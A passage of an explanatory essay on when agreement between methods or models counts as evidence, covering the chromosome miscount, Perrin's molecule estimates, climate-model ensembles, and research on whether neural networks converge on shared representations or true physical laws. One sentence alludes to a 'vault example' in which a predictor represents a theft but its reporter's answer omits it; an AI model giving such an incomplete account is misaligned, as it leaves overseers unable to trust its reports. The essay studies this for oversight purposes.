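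Researchers in several countries then reported 48 as well. Each examined new tissue, but they typically used similar techniques, cutting preserved tissue into thin slices, staining it and drawing what they saw under a microscope. The chromosomes lay in a tangle, and a slice might cut one in half or miss it. Counting them took judgement, and researchers kept looking when their count differed from the accepted number.

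A better technique alone did not correct the error. In 1952, T. C. Hsu described how to spread chromosomes out by swelling cells with a weak salt solution, but he still reported 48. A Swedish group later counted 46 repeatedly in liver cells from human embryos. They set the work aside because they couldn't find the other two chromosomes.

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan finally published the correct number of human chromosomes, 46, in 1956. They had treated embryonic lung cells with a weak salt solution and a drug that stops cells during division, when chromosomes are easiest to see. Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon confirmed the result by counting 23 pairs in testis cells, at a stage when chromosomes pair up. This was better confirmation than another count on the usual kind of slide, because a different tissue and stage of division would be less likely to produce the same miscount.

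The earlier confirmations of 48 human chromosomes came from separate laboratories, but they were not fully independent, because the researchers shared a method that left room for doubt and resolved that doubt with the same expectation. *From 48 to 46*, a 1974 study by the historian Malcolm Kottler, examined how technique and preconception combined to preserve the mistake.

### Perrin and the number of molecules

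The French physicist Jean Perrin had a stronger case for agreement when he argued that molecules exist. At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still regarded molecules as a useful fiction. If molecules are real, a given amount of gas should contain a definite number of them. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance, such as about 32 grams of oxygen.

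One of Perrin's methods used tiny grains of resin floating in water. Air is thinner higher up because gravity pulls molecules down while their motion scatters them, and Perrin expected the grains to behave the same way. Heavier particles thin out over a shorter distance. The density of air falls by half about every 5.5 kilometres. If the number of grains falls by half every 30 micrometres, a distance about 180 million times shorter, then each grain's weight, minus buoyancy, must be about 180 million times that of an average air molecule. Perrin could calculate a grain's weight from its size and density, so he could then calculate the weight of a molecule and, from that, Avogadro's number.

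In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin compared this result with estimates from very different phenomena. The table gives them in units of 10²² molecules per mole, in which the modern value is 60.2.

| Phenomenon | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Movement and distribution of small grains | 65, 68.3, 68.8, 69 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near a critical temperature | 75 |
| Blue of the sky | 60 |
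| Spectrum of heat radiation | 64 |
| Charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity | 60, 62.5, 64, 71 |

The estimates of Avogadro's number from resin grains, the colour of the sky and the decay of radium rely on different measurements, so an error in one, such as a wrong grain size, would not affect the others. If molecules did not exist, it would be very surprising for such different calculations to give numbers this close. There was also little chance of a match by luck, because Avogadro's number could have had almost any size.

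The four estimates from grains in the table are close together, but all are 8% to 15% too high. They relied on similar materials and closely related theory, so a shared error may have affected all of them. Someone with only these four might have taken their agreement as a sign of precision. The other estimates are more scattered, but several are much closer to the modern value.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 2009 that the agreement did not prove molecules exist, because each calculation already assumes the molecular theory. In his view, Perrin's achievement was to connect the theory to measurements in a consistent way. Still, the theory could easily have failed this test, since different methods might have required very different numbers of molecules.

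### Agreement between simplified models

Scientists cannot always vary their measurements as Perrin did, especially when predicting the future, but they can compare mathematical models with different assumptions. Philosophers call this robustness analysis.

In 1966, the American biologist Richard Levins defended comparing several models as a way to learn from models that are all false in some respect. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". A model of an animal population has to leave out most of what affects the animals. If several models leave out different things and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one omission.

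Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this reasoning works only in special cases. If we know which model is true, its predictions are true and we don't need the others. If we know only that at least one model is true, any result they all share must be true. But if every model may be false, a shared result may come from an error they share. Three models of a rabbit population that all leave out foxes could agree on a number that is much too high.

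Levins replied that models can share a core that scientists have other reasons to accept. In 2006, the philosopher Michael Weisberg developed this idea using models of predators and their prey. Many such models imply that killing both species at the same rate will, on average, increase the prey relative to the predators. This result can hold even when other details of the models change, because it comes from how the two populations affect each other. Fishing records from the Adriatic fit this result, since predatory fish such as sharks made up a larger share of the catch when the First World War reduced fishing.

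On Weisberg's account, agreement between the models shows which assumptions produce the result. Scientists still need evidence that those assumptions hold in the real sea.

Climate models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Research centres in several countries simulate the atmosphere and oceans and often compare their predictions. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked when agreement would make a prediction more trustworthy. Agreement would be better evidence if scientists had good reason to think that at least one model was right about the prediction, or if the models were much more likely to agree on a true prediction than on a false one.

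Parker concluded that scientists had not shown that either condition held for the climate models of the time. Researchers had assembled the collection from available models, without designing it to cover every plausible error. The models also shared limitations. For instance, clouds are often too small to appear individually in a global simulation, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. And predictions about conditions unlike any on record are hard to test against the past.

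In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 climate models and estimated that they were equivalent to only about eight independent models. Modelling centres share ideas and computer code, so another model may add little new information.

Parker's argument is about how much confidence the models' agreement adds. It does not undermine the evidence that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, which includes temperature measurements and well-tested physics. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has been more optimistic about agreement. She argues that it supports climate models when they share a causal core, such as the effect of greenhouse gases, and when varied evidence supports the assumptions they combine with that core.

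### Could successful science have been different?

Even when many methods support a theory, scientists might have developed another successful theory if history had gone differently. In *Constructing Quarks* (1984), Andrew Pickering argued that physicists could have built an equally successful physics without quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. The physicist Sheldon Glashow argued instead that intelligent aliens would arrive at the same basic account of matter as ours.

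In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking described this as a dispute between contingency and inevitability. Both sides accept that people might never have developed physics, or might have done it badly. They disagree about whether a physics as successful as ours could have reached results that are not equivalent to ours.

Critics of contingency can reasonably ask to see such a physics, but the lack of an example is only weak evidence against contingency, since building one might take thousands of people many decades. James Cushing proposed a partial example in 1994. In 1927, Louis de Broglie presented a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions, and David Bohm developed it in 1952. Cushing argued that this version could have become the standard interpretation if events in the 1920s had gone slightly differently. But it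 makes the same predictions as the usual theory in the cases physicists have tested, so it better supports the claim that physics could have reached a different account of what exists than the claim that it could have reached different predictions.

As a compromise, Hacking suggested that history affects which questions scientists ask, but not the answer once a question is clear and they have the means to investigate it.

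Wars have separated scientific communities long enough to test part of this. Clancy describes a study of the First World War in which the share of scientists' citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% after the war began. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The American Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

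These cases support Hacking's claim about questions. They provide less evidence about his claim that the answers are fixed, because the studies mainly measured what each side worked on and did not systematically compare their answers to the same questions. Language models would also be a poor test of that claim, because they learn from human writing and so start with human concepts and many of our answers.

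## Measurements inside neural networks

Researchers can compare neural networks by their outputs and also by the lists of numbers each layer uses to encode a picture or a sentence, whereas historians can compare only what investigators wrote down. If separately trained networks encode the world in the same way, they may have learned the same facts about it, which could be a reason to trust their agreement even on questions nobody can check.

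### Comparing two encodings

Researchers compare how two networks arrange the same set of inputs, and in particular whether inputs that are close together in one network are close together in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096. Training also starts from random weights, so the third number in one list doesn't correspond to the third number in the other.

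In this invented example, two networks each encode five words as a single number.

| Word | Network A | Nearest word in A | Network B | Nearest word in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | dog | 1 | dog |
| dog | 2 | cat | 2 | cat |
| wolf | 4 | dog | 9 | bus |
| car | 9 | bus | 4 | bus |
| bus | 10 | car | 5 | car |

The mutual nearest neighbours score takes the *k* closest inputs to each input in each network, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by *k*, and averages over all inputs. With *k* = 1, the networks match on every word except "wolf", so they score 0.8. If network B had arranged the words at random, they would score about 0.25 on average.

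Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes the whole arrangement into account. Let *X* be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in network A's encoding, after subtracting each column's average, and let *Y* be the same for network B. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry in a table, adding the squares and taking the square root. The score is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. When each encoding is a single number, as here, CKA is simply the square of the ordinary correlation, which comes to 0.12. Without "wolf" it would be 0.96. A single misplaced word can change the overall arrangement a great deal while affecting few nearest neighbours, so two reasonable measures can give very different impressions of the same networks.

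### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks learn to represent the world that casts them.

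Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, grouped by how well they performed on a collection of visual tasks. The models that performed well encoded photographs in similar ways, while the weak ones varied more. Next, they compared vision models with language models by having the vision models encode pictures from Wikipedia and the language models encode the captions. They then checked whether the ten captions closest to a given caption belonged to the ten pictures closest to its picture. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

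However, the highest of these scores was only about 0.16 out of 1, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Random arrangements would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong similarity obscured by noise or weak similarity with major differences left to explain.

They suggested three reasons why networks might converge:

- **More tasks.** Fewer encodings work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that learn many tasks have fewer ways to differ.
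- **Larger networks.** If one encoding is best, a large network is more likely to be able to represent it.
- **Simplicity.** Networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and larger networks may have a stronger tendency to do so.

These causes could also produce a shared mistake. If the answers to a thousand tasks contain the same error, the encodings that work well for all those tasks will include it. A shared bias toward simplicity can also produce agreement on a false theory, as Quine's tied theories illustrated.

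Huh and colleagues compared their finding to the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, where all happy families are alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, strong models might all be alike while weak models are weak in different ways. But the Platonic hypothesis also requires the encoding that strong models share to reflect reality, and they could all share one that doesn't.

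To support it, the researchers proved a result about networks in an idealised world that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. The best encoding for this task makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. For example, if orange appears in 10% of scenes but in 40% of scenes that contain red, the value for the pair is log 4. If pictures and words both record every event exactly, with one picture and one description per event, then the same pairs occur together equally often in both. A network trained on pictures and another trained on words will therefore learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some support for this outside the idealised world. How often colours occur together in pictures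 and how often colour words occur together in text both produce roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the proof doesn't cover pictures and descriptions that leave information out, as real ones do. For example, a sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and no photograph clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also noted that developers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could push models toward human-like encodings even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Systems built for a single narrow purpose might not converge at all.

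"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" says that false statements might become less common as models grow, provided that future training data are diverse and complete enough. But it also predicts that the biases of larger models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately. The same presumably goes for mistakes in the data, such as the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.

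### Chance similarity in large networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores tend to rise with network size even when the networks' encodings are unrelated. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, which predicts that encodings become more similar as networks grow.

Two unrelated networks can get a high CKA score when their encodings are wide, meaning that each input is represented by many numbers. With only a few inputs and thousands of numbers for each, some of the numbers in one network will line up with some in the other by chance. For *n* inputs and width *d*, the CKA score expected by chance is of order *d*/*n* when *d* is small compared with *n*. For two equally wide encodings made of independent random numbers, it is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), so a thousand inputs and a width of a thousand would give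 a score of about 0.5. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width, where *k* is the number of neighbours counted for each input. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons. The highest of many scores tends to be higher by chance than the highest of a few, so the best match between deep networks will tend to be higher than between shallow ones, even if the networks are unrelated.

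The correction that Gröger and colleagues developed works by shuffling. They keep one network's encodings in order, shuffle the other's so that each picture has the wrong caption, and calculate the score again. Repeating this, for instance 200 times, gives the range of scores that chance produces. They set a threshold near the top of that range, typically one that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, and measure how far the real score exceeds it:

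corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the real score is below the threshold. A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When researchers report the best match among many layers, the correction also uses the best match from each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again using 1,024 pictures with captions, and tested how closely each similarity measure tracked the language models' ability. For CKA, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

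The researchers therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs they place near each other. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with identical overall arrangements would also have identical neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the contrast between nearest-neighbour scores and CKA is hard to interpret because the measures differ in more than scale. A nearest-neighbour score compares only the order of distances, while CKA depends on their size. Networks may order distances the same way even if the distances themselves differ, whether in small neighbourhoods or across the whole arrangement.

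### Testing with millions of pictures

Agreement on nearest neighbours also depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. With only 1,024 captioned pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a photograph of a red sports car may be a photograph of a lorry, because there is nothing closer. A language model given the captions may produce the same match for the same reason. With a million pictures, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car, so the two models no longer agree even though both matches are sensible.

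*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by increasing the number of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours per model, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on larger collections, so having more inputs does not by itself explain the fall.

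The score remained stable as the collection grew when the researchers always used the nearest 1% of pictures as neighbours, which means 150,000 neighbours for each picture in a collection of 15 million. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad groups, such as vehicles and animals, but arrange the members of each group differently. Koepke and colleagues argue that the agreement that survived Gröger's correction was also this broad, because it was measured with ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%.

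Newer language models only partly continued the trend of the original experiment. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge than those in the original experiment didn't become more similar to vision models at the predicted rate, and their similarity scores seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when language models were judged on tests closer to predicting text. Most of this work kept the vision models fixed, so it doesn't establish what would happen if vision and language models improved together.

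The original experiment paired each picture with one caption, but a picture can fit many captions and vice versa. When Koepke and colleagues added eleven generated captions per picture, or twelve generated pictures per caption, the scores fell again. This drop is weaker evidence against convergence, because it partly reflects how the measure works. If a collection contains several pictures of the same scene but only one caption, a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture of that scene, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to describe a different scene.

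The researchers also tested whether short captions were hiding a similarity that fuller descriptions would reveal, by giving the language models descriptions of up to 500 words. Similarity between the vision and language models rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, which depends mostly on the broadest differences between inputs, it reached 83–92% of the similarity among vision models. When the researchers instead compared the rank order of all the distances, it reached only 51–58%.

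A network trained only on pictures and a network trained only on text have relatively little in common apart from their subject, so similarity between their encodings would be some of the best evidence that the world itself causes networks to encode things alike. Such similarity exists, but it is coarse. Networks trained on the same kind of data are much more alike, but they also share more of the other causes that could produce similar encodings.

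### Translating between models and between brains

A different kind of experiment tests whether two arrangements are alike enough to translate one into the other. The task is like matching two maps of the same country that have no place names and differ in scale and orientation. If the towns form a distinctive enough pattern, someone could match the dots on one map to those on the other from that pattern alone.

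Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, which are encodings that place passages with similar meanings close together. They took a million passages encoded by one model and a million different passages encoded by another. The translator never saw the same passage in both forms. It had to meet several requirements at once:

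- Another network, trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
- An embedding translated into the other model's form and back should return to where it started.
- Passages that were close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

To test the translator, the researchers translated an embedding from one model and looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings produced by the other, one of which encoded the same passage. For most pairs of models, the closest match was the right one more than 90% of the time. Comparing embeddings without translating them almost never found the right one when the models came from different families.

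The researchers trained the translators on questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and the translators did much worse on medical records. The score for one pair of models fell from 84% to 1%, though another pair's stayed at 100%. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. The similarity may therefore be less universal than the paper's title suggests.

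The main result is still hard to explain unless the models are similar in detail. However, the hypothesis that Jha and colleagues tested applies only to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. Two maps copied from the same faulty survey would also line up perfectly. A successful translation shows that the arrangements match, but not where the match came from.

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) extended this approach to people. They used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph. For each person, they trained a separate network to turn the scans into embeddings that were similar across repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for rotations that would align the eight sets of embeddings, using only photographs seen by a single person.

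The researchers tested the match on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. They took one person's embedding of a photograph, rotated it, and ranked another person's 515 embeddings by how close they were to it. The correct photograph came first 82% of the time, and its average rank was 2.11, compared with 258 by chance. The correlation between different people's distances was only about 0.63 when the researchers aligned people in pairs, so two people's embeddings can be similar enough to match photographs without being arranged identically.

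Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that all eight networks had the same design and objective, which may have contributed to the similarity. Human brains also share a biology, and most people see the same optical illusions. If two people look at two equal lines and both see the same one as longer, their brain activity may be similar because they are making the same mistake.

### Similar encodings on wrong answers

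A supervisor would need these experiments to show that the networks' encodings are similar, that the similarity comes from the world, and that the encodings are accurate. The measurements so far mainly test whether the encodings are similar. Two networks could both make the mistake of placing whales closer to sharks than to dogs. If they also arranged everything else in the same way, they would still get a perfect similarity score, because the calculation compares the networks only with each other.

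In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models' encodings are more alike when the models are right. They gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They compared the encodings on hard problems, which at most four models solved, with those on easy problems, which at least ten solved. The encodings were more alike on the hard problems, with an average CKA score of 0.897, than on the easy ones, with an average of 0.830.

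These scores don't include Gröger's correction. Each group contained only about 200 problems, while the models use well over a thousand numbers for each encoding, so much of the similarity could be due to chance. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another, higher than the 0.612 for trained networks in the same comparison. The gap between hard and easy problems is more credible than the scores, because the nearest-neighbour measure gave the same order (0.645 and 0.584) and its chance score is only about 0.02 for groups of this size.

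The gap also varied by subject. It was clear in science and on questions about common misconceptions, almost absent on common-sense questions, and reversed in mathematics, where scores were 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods while other subjects allow several, so models that succeed at arithmetic have to work in similar ways. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs separate testing. If it is right, similar encodings would be a better sign of success in mathematics than in most other subjects.

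The researchers also found that the models were much more alike in earlier layers than in later ones. They divided each model at the layer where a simple test could first predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA score was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models may encode a question similarly and then process it differently. So even an accurate encoding doesn't guarantee a true answer. In the vault example, the predictor represents the theft, but the reporter's answer omits it.

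The models were fairly small, with up to 14 billion weights in the main comparison, and none was superhuman at the tasks. The gap persisted when the researchers added two models of about 70 billion weights, but that is not enough to predict what would happen in far more capable systems. The results are still a counterexample to the idea that more similar encodings always mean better answers.

### Shared data as the explanation

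Networks may be alike mainly because they learn from similar records of the world. People photograph things that interest them, and they write about many of the same things. A vision model and a language model can therefore both learn that dogs go with leashes and cars go with roads, even if neither has learned anything about things people rarely photograph or describe. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement between vision and language models an expected result of overlapping internet data.

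Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share a structure but reject the conclusion that this structure must be a fundamental level of reality. They say it could instead come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth that affect all our data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly allows that networks may converge on a statistical model of whatever process generates their data, but objects to treating this as evidence of a single underlying reality.

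Training methods can matter too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives the example of a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, where the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances between inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the test inputs also affect the result, because an encoding depends on both the model and the input. Two networks may seem alike when tested on photographs of animals but quite different when tested on medical scans.

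The world and shared data partly overlap as explanations for why networks are alike, since photographs of cars resemble one another partly because cars do. Where human records are accurate, networks that copy them will also learn about the world. The difference matters where the records are wrong or incomplete. An error in the records should tend to make networks less alike if their similarity comes from the world, because each works around the error differently, but if it comes from the records, they can share the error and remain just as similar.

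Researchers could study networks that learn from something other than human writing and photographs. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models of atomic interactions that represent atoms' surroundings in similar ways. But researchers would still have to rule out shared data and methods as the cause, which is difficult with systems that other people have already built.

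A more decisive experiment would vary the world separately from the texts that describe it. Researchers could invent several islands, each with its own animals, plants and rules about how they interact, and generate texts about them in the styles of different imaginary writers. They would train pairs of networks on non-overlapping texts and measure how similarly they encode the same new sentences, correcting for chance similarity and using enough sentences to test fine detail.

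| Training texts for the two networks | If the world causes the similarity | If the records cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Same island, different writers | High | Low |
| Different islands, same writers | Low | High |

The result would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the size of each effect would indicate how much each cause contributes.

The same islands could be used to test accuracy. Suppose red berries are poisonous on one island, but both groups of writers say they are safe. The writers also mention, without explaining why, that animals that eat the berries are often ill the next day. A network that learned from these clues would encode red berries with the poisons, while one that learned the writers' belief would encode them with the foods. If both networks put the berries with the foods and their similarity score is as high as it is for facts the writers got right,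 a supervisor can't use a high score to tell whether two models share knowledge or a misconception.

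## Controlled experiments where the true laws are known

In physics, researchers can run an experiment much like the one with the islands by simulating a world whose laws they chose. They train networks on the simulated data, then check whether the networks predict new cases, whether they have learned the same theory as each other, and whether that theory is the true one. A network can predict new cases correctly without having learned the true theory.

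### Networks that learn mechanics

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on mechanics problems to test whether they would learn the same textbook theory. A pendulum's Hamiltonian is its kinetic energy plus its potential energy, while its Lagrangian is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Each has its own method for calculating the pendulum's acceleration, and both methods give the same correct answer.

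The researchers' design, which they named MASS, makes a prediction in three steps:

1. For each physical system, such as a pendulum or a weight on a spring, a small network takes the position *x* and the velocity *y* and returns a single number, *S*.
2. A fixed calculation works out how *S* changes as *x* and *y* change, and combines the results into 172 candidate terms.
3. A final layer, which all the systems share, gives each term a weight and adds the terms up to predict the acceleration.

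Training adjusts *S* and the weights until the predictions fit the data, and the two together make up the network's theory. Write *T* for the energy of motion, *V* for the stored energy, and *Sₓ* for the rate at which *S* changes with *x*, with further subscripts for further rates of change. The two textbook theories are then

Hamiltonian: *S* = *T* + *V*, acceleration = −*Sₓ*

Lagrangian: *S* = *T* − *V*, acceleration = (*Sₓ* − *Sₓᵧ y*) / *Sᵧᵧ*

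For a pendulum in suitable units, *T* is *y*²/2 and *V* is 1 − cos *x*, and both recipes give −sin *x*.

Fu and colleagues first trained 50 networks on each of four systems separately. The networks differed only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. For each network, they recorded how much every term contributed to the prediction on 512 examples, reduced those contributions to the single pattern that explained most of their variation, and correlated the patterns of different networks. Most of the correlations were close to 1, and a few were close to −1, which means the same pattern with its sign reversed. They concluded that the networks had learned the same theory, but they also report that on these simple systems the pattern mostly follows the true acceleration. Any two networks that predict acceleration well would therefore have similar patterns, whatever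 formulas they used, so the correlations are better evidence that the networks make the same predictions than that they learned the same theory.

Another measure does distinguish the theories. The researchers found the combination *c*₁*T* + *c*₂*V* that best fitted each network's *S*, and counted the network as Hamiltonian if the coefficients had the same sign and as Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. They applied this measure to networks trained on a growing set of systems, starting with the spring and then adding the pendulum, gravity, a spring that obeys special relativity, and two invented relativistic systems.

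With only the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian and the rest were Lagrangian. From the gravity problem onward, most were Lagrangian.

One network that had mastered the spring failed at the pendulum, and another failed when it reached gravity, so their earlier theories had fitted the data without being right. Others failed early but recovered when harder systems were added to the training, perhaps because the extra constraints steered them toward a theory that worked for every system. The order of the systems also mattered, as networks that started with the spring kept relying on terms multiplied by *x*, while those that started with harder systems relied more on other terms.

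Fu and colleagues tested how well the successful networks' contributions could be converted into the terms of each textbook theory. The table gives R², the share of variation that the conversion explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
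| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The Lagrangian fits better every time, though on the relativistic spring the difference is negligible.

### How far the design built in the answer

The Hamiltonian recipe needs momentum, but the networks' data contained velocity. The two are equal for an ordinary pendulum of unit mass but differ near the speed of light. The Hamiltonian therefore could not fit the relativistic systems well, and Fu and colleagues concede that the shift to the Lagrangian is "not extremely surprising". Their explanation doesn't cover gravity, where velocity and momentum are still equal and both recipes work, so the switch at that stage must have some other cause.

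The design also limited what the networks could discover. Each had to build its theory mainly from one quantity and its rates of change, which is the form the two textbook theories share, and the 172 terms already included the ones both theories need. The spring, by contrast, constrains the networks too little. Its acceleration is −*x*, and *x* is one of the terms, so a network can predict the motion perfectly with almost any *S*. One network spread its answer over 42 sizeable terms when one would have been enough, so calling such a network Hamiltonian doesn't mean much.

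Networks that share a design, an objective and a set of physical systems are also barely independent. Early tests suggested that wider and deeper networks agree more, but the other architectures the researchers tried trained much less stably. The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian theories are both correct for a pendulum, so neither camp could have been proved wrong. They were closer to Quine's theories tied for first place. Harder systems exposed some theories as wrong, which is the more useful result for a supervisor.

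### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse, which let him predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law.

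A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, and its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula linking the predicted force to the two masses and the distance between them. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions,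 and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which includes one of the masses, *m*₁, but neither the other mass nor the distance.

The test could be passed, since the program found Newton's law all five times when the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. But a search for a formula that fits poor predictions could return almost anything, so the differences among the five formulas from the network matter less than the fact that all five were wrong.

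The researchers also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network fills in missing answers. They made 100 small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the planets' true state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a copy of the network on each set and compared the copies' answers to new questions. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones, whereas a network that had organised its knowledge by Newton's quantities would have given similar answers for similar states.

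The same study contains a clearer case of a shared shortcoming. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on records of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. More than 99% of the moves that the networks rated most likely were legal. But when the researchers trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong while still producing a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. On the probe, all five kinds tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Training had rewarded the networks for predicting the next move, which did little to make them track the rest of the board accurately. Comparing only their predicted moves would not have revealed that the five architectures shared this flaw.

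A network trained on text about Newton's law won't necessarily apply it either. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five simulated solar systems, with the true force at ten of the 450 positions in each. They didn't tell the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining positions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. This was a small test of models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

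### Choosing between Kepler and Newton

Part of the orbit network's failure came from the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and an untrained network has no information about which bins are neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and could recover the order of the bins only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances accurately, and so can't calculate gravity.

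Liu and colleagues then trained networks on exact coordinates for a single planet, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions a network could use and tested how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal encodings.

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
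| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

A network can work out a planet's velocity from two recent positions and then apply Newton's law. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The ellipse networks predicted the orbits more accurately, because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise. A developer who chose by predictive accuracy would therefore choose a network that used Kepler's ellipses over one that used Newton's law.

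An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of one planet around one sun, but not when a third body pulls the planet off course. Networks that had fitted ellipses to undisturbed orbits could all fail when a passing star bent one, just as models that had seen only slow objects could all fail near the speed of light. More data of the same kind would not help. Vafa and colleagues' 10 million solar systems left out the very small pull between planets, so they included no case in which the ellipse fails. MASS was trained on only six systems, but their laws differed, so they could expose wrong theories.

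Liu and colleagues could steer their networks toward Newton's law because they already knew it. They tried a memory of two positions because the law requires only two, and they searched the encodings for forces because they knew forces mattered. With an undiscovered law, nobody would know which memory length to choose or what to look for. Even finding a force in the encodings doesn't prove that the network uses it to make predictions. The world-model theorems don't resolve these problems, since they concern agents that succeed at many long and varied goals, and predicting orbits is a single task.

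### Models of molecules and materials

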